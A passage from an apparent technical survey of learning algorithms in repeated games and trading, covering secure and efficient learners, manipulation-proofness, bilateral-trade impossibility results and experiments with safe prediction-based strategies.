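Crandall and Goodrich give much less information to the learner, which sees only its own actions and payoffs. They call an algorithm secure if, whatever the other players do, its long-run average payoff is close to the most that a single fixed action can guarantee. They call it efficient if copies of it, playing each other, reach an outcome where no alternative would make every player better off by more than a small margin.

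Their starting point is a rule with an aspiration level α. The learner repeats its last action if that action's payoff r was at least α, and otherwise picks an action at random. It then updates its aspiration to

α ← λα + (1 − λ)r, with λ just below 1.

When two such learners play the Stag Hunt starting with α = 100 and λ = 0.99, only mutual Stag satisfies either of them at first, so they play at random. Their aspirations take roughly 30 rounds to fall to 75, the level at which playing Hare against Stag becomes good enough. Random play produces mutual Stag in a quarter of rounds, so the learners are very likely to reach it before then, and they stay there once they do. In Crandall and Goodrich's experiments, these learners settled on mutual Stag, while EXP3 and Q-learning settled on mutual Hare.

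An opponent can exploit this rule by "pumping" it. The opponent inflicts losses until the learner's aspiration falls far enough for it to accept its safest action, then lets the learner win until its aspiration rises and it starts experimenting again. Crandall and Goodrich's improved version, SALT, occasionally resets its aspiration to a new level and tracks which levels have led to good payoffs. If high aspirations lead to losses, it learns to choose the safe level and plays its safest action.

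Crandall and Goodrich prove that SALT is secure against any opponent, assuming that its estimates reflect its losses and that it eventually chooses the levels that have given it the highest payoffs. Their evidence for SALT's efficiency is mostly experimental. They also prove that, under the simpler rule, every two-player game has a range of aspirations from which slow learners are likely to reach an efficient outcome.

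They also simulated a population of five algorithms, in which those that earned more became more common. Over 50 random games, SALT took over the population. It could invade a population of EXP3 players if at least 10.16% of its matches were against other SALT players. But in purely competitive games it lost slightly to EXP3, whose guarantee allows for randomised play. No rival in these simulations knew SALT's rule and planned against it.

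### How one deviating player profits

In *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, Shah and Marden (2026) examine what happens when one player departs from a rule designed to maximise welfare. The rule is completely uncoupled, meaning each player uses only its own past actions and payoffs. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Each player is either content or discontent. A content player repeats its action and experiments only very rarely. If its payoff changes, it usually becomes discontent and plays at random. After a payoff of u, a discontent player becomes content with probability

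ε^(b(1−u)),

where ε is small and b is a parameter between 0 and 1. For two discontent players to settle on an outcome together, both must become content, which has probability ε^(b(2−W)), where W is the outcome's welfare. The players thus settle most easily where welfare is highest, and they rarely leave any outcome once they have settled. As ε shrinks, they spend almost all their time at the welfare maximum. The result requires the game to be interdependent, which means that any group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it.

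Suppose both players use b = 1/2 in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and player 1 then switches to b = 1. The last two columns give the power of ε in the probability of settling on each outcome, so the outcome with the lowest number prevails.

| Player 1, player 2 | Payoffs | Welfare | Both use b = 1/2 | Player 1 uses b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0.8, 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
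| Cooperate, defect | 0, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Defect, defect | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Player 1 raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 by being harder to satisfy. Player 2 gets nothing, and welfare falls by a fifth. If everyone already uses b = 1, player 1 cannot raise b further, but Shah and Marden construct another rule that gives the deviator its highest possible payoff in every interdependent game.

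Their general theorem states that no completely uncoupled algorithm F has both of these properties:

- if every player follows F, the players end up only at welfare-maximising outcomes in every finite interdependent game;
- in every such game, no player can raise its long-run payoff by switching alone to another completely uncoupled algorithm.

The proof uses the same Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1 follows F but gives it false payoffs, replacing 0.2 with 0.01, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.8 with 0.9. Under these payoffs, mutual cooperation has a welfare of 0.52, and the outcome in which only player 1 defects has a welfare of 0.9. If F maximises welfare in every game, it must lead the players to the latter, where player 1's true payoff is 0.8.

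Shah and Marden also prove that no completely uncoupled algorithm can maximise welfare in every interdependent game if one player deviates non-strategically, either by always repeating the same action or by always playing at random.

The theorem is consistent with Crandall and Goodrich's work, which uses a weaker criterion than maximum welfare. By their definition, the outcome in which only player 1 defects is efficient, because no other outcome is better for both players. The theorem also does not rule out algorithms that work in narrower classes of games. Brafman and Tennenholtz give one for games in which both players always get the same payoff. The players act at random at first, then each repeats the action it was using when the highest payoff first appeared. Neither gains by deviating, because both want the same outcome.

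### What a player must see in order to punish

In Shah and Marden's proof, as in Brafman and Tennenholtz's example, the deviator behaves exactly like an honest player with different payoffs. Punishing this behaviour would also punish honest players, so it could not support efficiency in both games.

A player that knows the payoffs and sees the other's actions does not face this problem. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that defects against a grim trigger gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round. Detection need not be immediate, because a deviator detected after m rounds gains only 2m, which is negligible in a long enough game.

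Okumura's buyer is in a better position than a completely uncoupled player because it sees both the payment and the delivery, and so can tell when the seller has broken the terms. ESEP punishes this by leaving.

Deciding when to punish is harder if the players see each other's actions but not the rules that generate them. In Clifton and Riché (2020), *Towards cooperation in learning games*, a cooperative partner is still learning and sometimes acts at random, so a single bad action is weak evidence that it isn't cooperating. Their algorithm, learning tit-for-tat, compares a model of how a cooperative learner would behave with a model that can fit any behaviour. If the second model fits the partner's actions significantly better, the algorithm minimises the partner's reward for an episode of 20 rounds.

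Clifton and Riché tried the algorithm in a Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game where two players collect coins. Two copies of it reached the highest total payoff. They also paired a copy with an opponent that simulated the algorithm's test for defection and defected whenever it expected to go undetected. This pair eventually reached the highest total payoff too. The designer still has to choose how sensitive the test should be. A more sensitive test leaves less room for such defections, but it also makes the algorithm punish cooperative partners more often for actions they took at random.

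## Which guarantees can be held together

A buyer in the trading model might want its algorithm to be consistent, partially safe and welfare efficient, and also to guarantee what Okumura's December 2026 version calls no dynamic rent extraction. This means that every type keeps at least its static screening rent against any revenue-maximising adaptive seller. That rent is what the type would keep if the seller posted the highest price that maximises revenue under its prior. In the running example this price is 2, so the rents for valuations 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 0 and 1. The guarantee must hold for every prior that gives each valuation positive probability, because the buyer does not know the seller's prior.

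The following table assumes that at least two positive valuations are possible.

| Algorithm | Consistent | Partially safe | No dynamic rent extraction | Welfare efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always opt out | No | Yes | No | No |
| Always buy | No | No | No | Only if an indifferent seller delivers |
| No external regret | Yes | No | No | Yes, for any fixed prior |
| Explore-Exploit-Punish | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
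| Explore-Signal-Exploit-Punish (ESEP) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Guarded Successive Elimination | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A buyer that always opts out is not consistent because it turns down even a free good, and with valuation 3 it forgoes a rent of 1. A buyer that always buys pays the maximum of 4 in every round and also keeps no rent. Against a no-regret buyer, every asymptotically optimal response by the seller leaves each type with no rent in the limit, so a buyer with valuation 3 again loses its rent.

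Explore-Exploit-Punish is ESEP without the signal and the low-price offer. Okumura proves in the May 2025 version that a buyer using Explore-Exploit-Punish against a best-responding adaptive seller ends up with θ − p if its valuation θ is at least the highest monopoly price p, and with zero otherwise. This payoff equals the static screening rent, a term that appears only in the December 2026 version.

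The December 2026 version has two guarded algorithms. Guarded Uniform Exploration is its form of Explore-Exploit-Punish. Guarded Successive Elimination adds the threat to leave to Successive Elimination, so the buyer opts out for good if the seller's terms change too much. It has the same guarantees in the table as Explore-Exploit-Punish but learns faster. Against stationary sellers, its average regret shrinks like 1/√T, up to a logarithmic factor, while that of Explore-Exploit-Punish shrinks like about T^(−1/3) because of its long trial phase. Over a million rounds, these rates are 0.001 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

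### Consistency, partial safety and efficiency together

ESEP is consistent, partially safe and welfare efficient, so these three guarantees are compatible, but no two of them imply the third. Explore-Exploit-Punish lacks only efficiency, and a no-regret algorithm lacks only partial safety. The buyer described earlier, which leaves permanently unless it gets the good for at most 0.1, lacks only consistency. Okumura notes that equilibrium strategies from the theory of repeated games also lack only consistency, because they rely on both sides being sophisticated and best-responding to each other.

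Whether an algorithm can be both consistent and partially safe depends on the seller's uncertainty about the buyer's valuation. Suppose everyone knew that the valuation was 3. The seller could then post a price just under 3 in every round. Because this seller is stationary, a consistent buyer would have to buy in nearly every round and would gain almost nothing. No consistent algorithm can be partially safe when there is only one possible positive valuation, a case Okumura does not discuss. Making the seller choose its terms early, as ESEP does, helps only if the seller is uncertain about the valuation.

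### Protecting every type's rent costs trade

Partial safety is weak because an algorithm can have it even if a seller takes nearly everything from every type but one. The guarantee of no dynamic rent extraction protects each type separately, but it conflicts with efficiency. Neither version of Okumura's paper states this conflict, but it follows from two results in the December 2026 version. One is the familiar result that a seller can earn close to the monopoly revenue of 4/3 against any consistent buyer by posting a price just under 2.

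Okumura also proves that no seller can earn more than its monopoly revenue against an algorithm with no dynamic rent extraction. If a strategy earns V per round in the running example, the seller can also use it in a second market, where valuation 1 has a probability slightly above 1/2 and valuations 2 and 3 share the rest equally. The best single price in this market is 1, so the buyers' rents are 0, 1 and 2. If every type keeps its rent, none pays more than 1 on average, and the seller earns at most 1. But almost three quarters of the second market has the same mix of valuations as the first, and the remaining buyers, who have valuation 1, never pay less than zero. The strategy therefore earns at least nearly 3V/4 in the second market. Since this cannot exceed 1, V can be at most 4/3, which is the monopoly revenue in the running example.

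This ceiling also explains why the guarantee implies partial safety, since a seller who can earn at most 4/3 cannot collect nearly 2, the average valuation.

Together, the two results imply that posting a price just under 2 is asymptotically optimal, since no strategy earns more in the limit. Okumura uses this to show that each type's guaranteed payoff is exactly its static screening rent. At this price, a buyer with valuation 1 almost never buys, so welfare is 5/3 instead of 2. Welfare is also lost in this way whenever the highest monopoly price is above some positive valuation. A consistent algorithm with no dynamic rent extraction therefore cannot be efficient under every asymptotically optimal response.

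By contrast, ESEP does not guarantee each type its rent under every prior. In the running example with ε = 0.1, it leaves the three types with 0.9, 0 and 1, so each keeps at least its rent. But the seller earns 1.37, above the ceiling of 4/3, so the guarantee must fail under some other prior. It fails, for example, when the only valuations are 1 and 2 and valuation 2 has probability 0.49.

| | Revenue at price 1 | Revenue at price 2 | Seller's choice | Valuation 1 keeps | Valuation 2 keeps |
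|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot market | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ESEP, ε = 0.1 | 1 | 1.031 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 |

Under ESEP, a seller that posts 2 also collects 0.1 from the 51% of buyers who reject that price. This extra 0.051 makes 2 the more profitable price, so a buyer with valuation 2 loses its whole rent of 1. On average, buyers keep 0.459 instead of 0.49.

A smaller ε makes such cases rarer. In the one-shot market, the seller switches from a price of 1 to a price of 2 when the probability of valuation 2 passes 0.5. Under ESEP, the seller switches at about 0.474 if ε is 0.1, and at about 0.497 if ε is 0.01. The prior is unlikely to fall between the ESEP threshold and 0.5, but if it does, a buyer with valuation 2 still loses the full rent.

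One could also let ε shrink towards zero as the game gets longer. For any given prior, the extra revenue would eventually be too small to tempt the seller away from a price that is strictly better in the one-shot market. If ε shrank slowly enough, a seller that optimised exactly would still deliver to everyone, because delivery would still earn a little. This is a sketch, and Okumura does not prove it. It is consistent with the conflict above, since a seller that ignored the excluded buyers would lose only a vanishing amount per round, and its response would still count as asymptotically optimal. Efficiency would therefore depend on the seller pursuing very small gains.

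### Users who choose what valuation to enter

Okumura's algorithms take the buyer's valuation as an input, which Okumura assumes is correct. In practice, a user has to enter it, such as an advertiser setting up a bidding tool. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, treat these entries as moves in a game between users, played through their learning agents. They call the game manipulation-free if truthful entries are a Nash equilibrium.

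A user can sometimes earn more by entering false information, even though the agent then no longer optimises for what the user really wants, because the entry also affects how everyone else responds. Kolumbus and Nisan give an example with two firms whose agents decide how much to produce. Each unit costs 1/2 to make, and the market price is 1 minus total output. If both firms enter their true costs, each earns 1/36 per round. If one firm enters a cost of 3/8 instead, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the firm earns 1/32. In the equilibrium of the users' game, both firms enter 2/5 and each earns only 1/50.

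In some games, users gain nothing by lying to their learning agents about their valuations. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) compares two auction formats. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the other side's bid, people who bid for themselves have no reason to misstate their valuations. With agents that use multiplicative weights, however, a user can gain by exaggerating. For example, a user with valuation 0.4 facing a rival with valuation 0.5 always loses when reporting truthfully, but by reporting 1 wins almost every time and pays about 0.27 on average. In a first-price auction between mean-based agents, if play converges, the user with the higher valuation wins and pays about the rival's valuation, and neither user gains by lying.

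ESEP gives users a strong reason to lie about their valuations. In the running example with ε = 0.1, a user with valuation 3 gains 1 by reporting it truthfully. If the user reports 1 instead, the algorithm rejects the seller's price of 2 and buys the good for 0.1, so the user gains 2.9.

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that the most a user can gain by misreporting to its own agent equals the agent's "within-range regret", the difference between what the agent earns for the user after a truthful entry and the most it could have earned after any other entry. Under ESEP, within-range regret is 0, 1.9 and 1.9 for valuations 1, 2 and 3. The identity nearly restates the definition, but it shows that the relevant comparison is with the whole course of play that a false entry would produce. External regret compares the agent's play only with single actions.

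### Why a better signal would not help

Other algorithms share ESEP's problem. Suppose an algorithm is efficient and every user does best to enter its true valuation. Each user then gets the good in nearly every round whatever valuation it enters, so its entry can affect only the average price it pays. If one entry led to a lower average price, every user would choose it, so all entries must lead to the same average price. Users with the lowest valuation will take part only if this price is no higher than their valuation.

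In the running example, the seller would then earn at most 1 per round. But if the algorithm is consistent, the seller can earn 4/3 by posting a price just under 2, so a best-responding seller would earn more than 1. Therefore, no algorithm can be consistent, efficient and proof against misreporting when the monopoly revenue exceeds the lowest valuation. Neither version of the paper contains this conclusion, which combines Okumura's result on consistent algorithms with standard reasoning about incentives.

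The argument above still applies when users lie in equilibrium, as long as each user's algorithm, combined with the user's habit of misreporting, is consistent for the user's true valuation. One can treat the combination as a single algorithm. This follows the reasoning of the revelation principle, which *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) explains for bargaining games. Under that principle, one can replace any equilibrium with an equivalent one in which people report truthfully and the mechanism applies their misreporting for them.

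With ESEP, users who lie give up consistency. If every user enters 1, the seller's best response is to post a price just under 1 while the algorithms explore. Everyone then buys, welfare reaches its maximum of 2, and users with valuations 1, 2 and 3 get surpluses of 0, 1 and 2. The seller will change its price well before everyone lies, because a price of 1 earns it more than a price of 2 once about 29% of the users with valuations 2 and 3 enter 1.

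These users do badly if the seller is stationary. At a constant price of 1.5, a user with valuation 3 that has entered 1 never buys after the exploration phase and forgoes 1.5 per round. Suppose the user thinks it faces either this seller or an adaptive one that expects truthful entries. Lying costs it 1.5 against the stationary seller and gains it 1.9 against the adaptive one, so lying has the higher expected payoff if the probability of the adaptive seller is above about 44%.

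Explore-Exploit-Punish does not have this problem. The seller's terms during exploration are the same for every type, and the algorithm picks whichever of them is best for the valuation entered, so a user can't get better terms by entering a false valuation. For example, if the seller posts a price of 2, a user with valuation 3 who enters 1 ends up with nothing. Okumura's proof for the guarded algorithms uses the same property, up to an error that vanishes as the game grows longer.

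### What could give way

A defender of ESEP could insist that users enter their valuations truthfully, as Okumura's model assumes. One way to enforce this is to have the algorithm learn the valuation itself, so that the user enters none. In an extension in the December 2026 version, the value of each delivery varies around a fixed mean, which the guarded algorithms learn from the rewards they observe. They keep both consistency and the protection of rents. This works only if the algorithm can measure rewards directly. An advertiser that tells the algorithm how much each sale is worth could understate the value of every sale, much as the deviating player in Shah and Marden's proof feeds its algorithm false payoffs. Okumura's extension also does not cover ESEP.

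The parties would disagree about whether truthful entry is desirable. Under ESEP, the seller and the users with valuation 1 do better if everyone enters their true valuation than if everyone enters 1. The other users each lose 1, and they are the ones whose entries would have to be policed.

Another option is to accept weaker protection. ESEP offers partial safety without protecting each type's rent, and in the running example buyers keep 0.63 on average, compared with 0.33 under Explore-Exploit-Punish. Someone choosing one algorithm for many buyers could reasonably accept a small risk that the prior falls in the range where some of them lose their rents. But weaker protection does nothing about misreporting, because the argument about entries did not rely on any form of safety.

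If the seller is assumed to break ties in favour of trade, ESEP with ε set to zero produces efficient trade, and every type keeps its static screening rent. This removes the conflict between rents and efficiency in theory, but the assumption is as fragile here as it was for a buyer that always buys. It also makes lying more attractive, since a user with valuation 3 that entered 1 would get the good for free and keep a surplus of 3 instead of 1. The assumption does not help with the conflict over entries, because there the seller strictly prefers 4/3 to 1.

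Truthful entry is the strongest of these replies because only it addresses misreporting. If nobody can enforce it, Explore-Exploit-Punish and Guarded Successive Elimination are the better choices, even though they lose trade with buyers whose valuations are below the monopoly price.

### When the seller's cost is also private

So far everyone has known that the good costs the seller nothing, and the only obstacle to efficient trade has been that the seller can earn more at a higher price. If the seller's cost is private too, efficient trade may be impossible even if the seller gives up its monopoly power.

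Myerson and Satterthwaite prove this for one buyer and one seller whose valuations are independent. (The seller's valuation is what it loses by giving up the good.) If each valuation can fall anywhere in an interval, and the two intervals overlap, then no trading arrangement can have all of these properties:

- the good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does;
- each side does best to report its valuation truthfully, given that the other does;
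- each side expects to gain at least zero, whatever its valuation;
- no outsider adds money.

Suppose both valuations are uniform between 0 and 1. One way to make both sides truthful is to charge the buyer the seller's valuation and pay the seller the buyer's valuation. Each trade then needs a subsidy equal to the gain from it. This subsidy averages 1/6 over all pairs of valuations, including those that don't lead to a trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that every efficient arrangement needs an average subsidy at least this large.

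Without a subsidy, the best the two sides can do is trade only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They then trade in 9/32 of cases instead of the efficient 1/2, but the missing deals are the least valuable, so they still get about 84% of the possible gains. A simple bargaining game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two.

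Repeating the game does not remove the obstacle if valuations stay fixed and both sides are free to choose their strategies, because the average delivery and payment for each pair of valuations would form a one-shot arrangement, and the theorem would apply to it.

The theorem depends on valuations that vary continuously. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example where the seller's valuation is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with probability 1/2. At a fixed price of 2, every worthwhile trade takes place. Since Okumura's buyers also have finitely many valuations, a private cost need not rule out efficiency. In the running example, suppose the seller's cost is 0 or 1.5 with equal probability. Buyers who declare a valuation of 2 or 3 could pay 1.5, and those who declare 1 could pay 1 but get the good only if the cost is 0. Neither side gains by lying, and all worthwhile trades take place.

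The impossibility also depends on the form of the payoffs. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. Okumura's buyer has neither feature, because its payoff is the value it receives minus what it pays. Garratt and Pycia also cite a series of results in which trade approaches efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

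A buyer that has committed to an algorithm can no longer misrepresent its valuation, which gives another way to avoid the impossibility. Okumura does not consider private costs, but the extraction argument extends to them. Suppose the seller has a private cost c for each delivery and faces a no-regret buyer. The buyer pays on average no more than its valuation θ for each delivery, so the seller can earn at most θ − c per round. The seller can get close to this by learning θ and charging slightly less, and it will do so whenever θ is above c. All worthwhile trade therefore takes place, and the seller keeps the gains.

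ESEP loses its efficiency in this setting. Suppose the seller's cost in the running example is 1.5. Its best price during exploration is now 3, which earns a profit of 1.5 from a third of the buyers. A buyer with valuation 2 rejects this price and then offers 0.1. The seller refuses because the offer does not cover its cost, so they miss a trade worth 0.5 per round. To prevent this, the buyer would have to offer more than the seller's cost, but the buyer does not know that cost.

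## Does the opponent really best-respond?

The adaptive seller knows the buyer's algorithm, plans over the whole game and maximises its revenue. Some guarantees need none of these assumptions. Consistency concerns only stationary sellers, and partial safety by definition holds against every seller. In the December 2026 version, Okumura proves that the guarded algorithms keep the buyer's long-run average payoff at or above zero, whatever the seller does. The guarantees about rents and welfare, however, hold only if the seller responds well, and a seller that responds badly can make both sides lose the trade.

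### A seller that does not know the algorithm

A seller needs less knowledge to exploit a no-regret buyer than it has in the model, because Okumura's extraction strategy requires only a bound on the buyer's regret.

A buyer that relies on a threat has more to lose from the seller's ignorance. Guarded Uniform Exploration, the December 2026 version's form of Explore-Exploit-Punish, keeps comparing the average payment since exploration with the average it recorded during exploration. It opts out for good once the two differ by more than

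C√(ln T / N) + C√(ln T / s),

where N is the number of times it tried each action during exploration and s the number of purchases since. In the running example, C is √2 times the sum of the highest valuation and the payment cap, or about 9.9. With a million rounds, N is about 24,000.

Suppose the seller charges 1.9 during exploration and then raises the price to 2.4 as a routine price experiment. A buyer with valuation 3 still gains 0.6 from each purchase. But after just under 20,000 purchases, the difference of 0.5 exceeds the allowance and the buyer leaves, with 93% of the game left. Welfare falls from 3 per round to 0. A seller that foresaw this would have kept its price at 1.9, or raised it by less than about 0.27, an increase too small for the test to detect in a game of this length.

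The seller in the model has only one buyer, so it cannot learn from its mistake. A platform that deals with thousands of advertisers using the same tool might learn from the first departures, but the advertisers who left would already have lost the chance to trade. Letting the buyer come back later would limit the damage, but the threat of leaving would then be weaker against a seller that expected the buyer to return. The May 2025 version considers restarts for a different purpose, to handle games of unknown length, and notes that they work if the seller cannot recognise the returning buyer.

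ESEP asks even more of the seller, since trade is efficient only if the seller can also read the buyer's signal.

### A seller that does not plan ahead

An impatient seller might raise the price to 2.4 on purpose. If the value it places on future revenue halves every 8,000 rounds, charging 2.4 until the buyer leaves is worth as much to it as a steady 1.96 per round, which is more than 1.9. An advertiser that bids thousands of times a day gets through 8,000 rounds in a few days at most, so the buyer's threat to leave fails only against a seller that cares little about next month's revenue.

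A seller that considers only the current round behaves differently from one that plans ahead. In Okumura's model, the buyer acts without seeing the current price. Okumura defends this as an approximation of advertising auctions, where the payment rule can be unclear even to someone who has read its description. Since the current price cannot affect the current purchase, a short-sighted seller charges the cap of 4 in every round. It is therefore a stationary seller, and any consistent buyer soon stops buying. Welfare goes to zero even under a no-regret algorithm, which is efficient against a seller that plans. Foresight lets a seller take the buyer's surplus, but it also gives the seller a reason to keep the buyer in the market.

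The result changes if the buyer sees each price first and accepts any price below its valuation. A short-sighted seller starts just under 2. If the buyer refuses, its valuation must be 1, and the seller drops to just under 1. If the buyer accepts, valuations 2 and 3 are equally likely, and the seller stays near 2 because that earns about 2 per round, while a price just under 3 would earn only about 1.5 on average. The buyer ends up with the good whatever its valuation, the seller averages 5/3 per round, and a buyer with valuation 3 keeps a surplus of 1 per round. A seller that planned ahead would start just under 3, because one lost sale barely reduces total revenue in a long game, and would end up with nearly all the surplus.

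### Short-sighted consumers facing a learning firm

In other markets the firm is the learner and its customers best-respond. Waizmann (2025), in *AI in Action*, studies a firm that uses Q-learning. The algorithm keeps an estimate of each action's profit, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally experiments. A new consumer arrives every round and never returns, so no consumer has a reason to manipulate the algorithm. All consumers know how the algorithm works. Waizmann calls it transparent if they also see its past data and the current state of the economy, and opaque if they see neither.

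In Waizmann's example, a retailer provides either high-quality or low-quality customer service, and a consumer with a defective product either asks for a repair or returns it. The economy has three possible states. In one of them, the payoffs to the retailer and the consumer are as follows.

| | Consumer asks for repair | Consumer returns product |
|---|---|---|
| High quality | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low quality | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

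If consumers could see the quality before choosing, they would ask for a repair only when it was high, and the algorithm would learn to provide high quality. Waizmann proves that with perfectly visible actions, the algorithm always learns the best single action to commit to. But if consumers receive even a slightly noisy signal, a transparent algorithm can get stuck on low quality.

Suppose the signal is right 99% of the time and the algorithm's data currently favour low quality, so the algorithm provides high quality only when it experiments, say once in 1,000 rounds. A consumer who sees the signal for high quality will still think there is about a 91% chance that the quality is low. Asking for a repair makes sense only if high quality is more likely than not, so the consumer returns the product. High quality then earns the retailer nothing and low quality earns it 1, which confirms the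 algorithm's estimates.

An opaque algorithm avoids this outcome because there are two other states, one where high quality is always more profitable for the retailer and one where low quality is. Suppose the three states are equally likely and consumers cannot tell them apart. Once the algorithm has learned what to do in the other two states, a consumer expects high quality at least a third of the time, and the same signal now raises that probability to at least 98%. Consumers therefore respond to the signal, so high quality earns the retailer about 2 in the state shown above, and the algorithm learns to provide it. In that state, the retailer's payoff rises from 1 to about 2 and the consumer's from 1 to about 3.

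Waizmann's general result for opaque algorithms requires a precise signal and enough variation in the firm's circumstances that every action is clearly best in some state. Any single consumer would still prefer to see the algorithm's data, because the harm from doing so falls on later consumers. Giving the opponent more knowledge can therefore lower welfare even when the opponent does not intend to exploit the learner.

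### When both sides plan ahead

Many papers show that an initially uninformed player can learn to obtain its Stackelberg value. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) argues that these results depend on at least one player not acting in its own long-term interest. It instead lets both players choose their algorithms and looks for pairs of algorithms that are best responses to each other. One player knows which game they are playing. The other receives a signal that reveals the game with some probability and is otherwise a random draw.

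The informed player can always obtain its Stackelberg value in some equilibrium, by playing its Stackelberg strategy every round while the other player uses a no-swap-regret algorithm. The uninformed player cannot always obtain its own Stackelberg value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct two equally likely games that give the uninformed player identical payoffs, so it cannot use its payoffs to tell which game it is playing. Its Stackelberg strategy differs between the games, but the informed player prefers the outcome of the first game in both. If the uninformed player tried to adapt, the informed player would always behave as if they were playing the first game. As a result, no equilibrium gives the uninformed player its expected Stackelberg value. However precise its information about the game, short of certainty, there are games in which this remains true.

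In some equilibria, the difficulty remains even though the uninformed player learns which game it is in. It cannot profit from this knowledge, because if it could, the informed player would have hidden the information. If the uninformed player got the same information from an outside source, it could obtain its Stackelberg value.

This reasoning also rules out full extraction in the running example when both sides choose their algorithms strategically. If every type paid its full valuation, a buyer with valuation 3 could copy the behaviour of a buyer with valuation 1 and gain 2 per round. Okumura's seller can extract everything because the buyer has committed to a no-regret algorithm and never reconsiders. This assumption fits a small advertiser that sets up a bidding tool and leaves it running. A large advertiser that reviews its results every week could change the tool, so the extraction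 theorem probably overstates that advertiser's losses.

If neither player knows the game, the one with the worse signal may do better. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give an example in which one player has an action that yields between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other, so that player can identify the game by trying the action once. The other player's payoffs are the same in both games, so that player learns nothing from them about which game it is.

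### Tests against three simulated opponents

A learner that doubts whether its opponent best-responds can hedge by using Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety, a method from *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017). The learner predicts the opponent's next move and assumes that the prediction is right with probability w and that the opponent otherwise best-responds to the learner's current strategy. It maximises its expected payoff on that assumption, but never risks falling more than r below its security value.

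The main test game extends Rock, Paper, Scissors to five moves by adding Spock and Lizard. A win scores 1 and a loss −1, but some pairs of moves give both players an extra 0.5 and others take 0.5 from both. Suppose the learner predicts Rock. Playing Spock earns 1.5 if the prediction is right and −0.5 against a best response. Playing Spock 60% of the time and Scissors 40% earns 0.7 in both cases. With r set at 1.5, the method switches to pure Spock when w reaches 0.6, where the possible gain of 0.8 balances the possible loss of 1.2.

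The figure of 0.7 depends on how the opponent breaks a tie. Against this mixture, Rock and Paper are equally good for the opponent, and if it chose Paper, the learner would get −0.1. Moving one percentage point of probability from Spock to Scissors makes Rock strictly better for the opponent and lowers the learner's payoff by only 0.02.

Damer and Gini ran 100-round matches, averaged over 100 repetitions, and compared six methods:

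- a best response to the prediction;
- Safe Policy Selection, which limits risk but does not consider a best-responding opponent;
- Restricted Nash Response, which plays an equilibrium of a game adjusted to the prediction;
- their own method without the safety limit;
- their own method with it;
- GIGA-WoLF, a no-regret algorithm that makes no predictions.

The other five predicted the opponent from its past moves, on the deliberately crude assumption that it was stationary.

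One opponent knew the learner's mixed strategy in each round and maximised its own payoff. In the five-move game, both versions of the new method did best against this opponent, after spending 10 to 20 rounds learning what kind of opponent it was. Safe Policy Selection earned only the security value of zero, and GIGA-WoLF earned more than that but less than the new method. A second opponent also knew the learner's strategy but tried to minimise the learner's payoff. Against this opponent, the methods with a safety limit quickly settled on the safest strategy, while the version of the new method without a limit did worse than Restricted Nash Response.

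The Traveller's Dilemma is the clearest example of caution lowering payoffs. Both players name a number from 1 to 10 and receive the lower of the two. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets an extra 1 and the other loses 1. Against the best-responding opponent, both players ended up with 1 when the learner used Safe Policy Selection, Restricted Nash Response, GIGA-WoLF or the plain best response, while both versions of the new method did well. (Damer and Gini call mutual 1 the game's Nash equilibrium, but any pair of equal numbers is one, since undercutting by 1 gains nothing. Only mutual 1 is strict.) A learner that commits to 10 gets 8 if the opponent names 9 and 10 if the opponent names 10, so total welfare is 18 or 20 instead of 2. If a hostile opponent names 1, the learner gets zero, only 1 less than its security value.

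In a third game, a pursuer and an evader choose among four locations. As the pursuer, the new method did best against the self-interested opponent, with or without the safety limit. Against the hostile opponent, only Safe Policy Selection and the new method with the limit found the safest strategy.

The remaining opponent, which Damer and Gini tried in the five-move game, used a simple form of learning. *Cooperation in Games* (Damer, 2019) explains that it watched the learner for 50 rounds and then best-responded to the strategy the learner had used so far. The methods that adjusted w or r reacted slowly, because 50 good rounds had led them to treat the opponent as harmless. The safety limit grows with past winnings, so a learner that had earned 1.5 in each of those rounds could then lose 1.5 per round for about 50 more before the limit had much effect.

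None of these opponents planned ahead. Even the one that knew the learner's strategy maximised its payoff one round at a time, so the experiments do not test the adaptive opponent in Okumura's model. Such an opponent could loosen the safety limit by letting the learner win early, and then exploit it.

### Evidence from auctions and cloud pricing

Field evidence on how buyers and sellers behave is older and indirect. Okumura cites Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, as evidence that firms use no-regret algorithms in advertising auctions. That study applies the inference method described earlier, which assumes low regret, to bids in Microsoft's search auctions. The same bids are compatible with many valuations, each implying a different level of regret. The data would show that an advertiser was bidding badly if every possible valuation implied high regret,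 but without separate information about the valuation, they cannot show that it was bidding well, let alone which algorithm it used.

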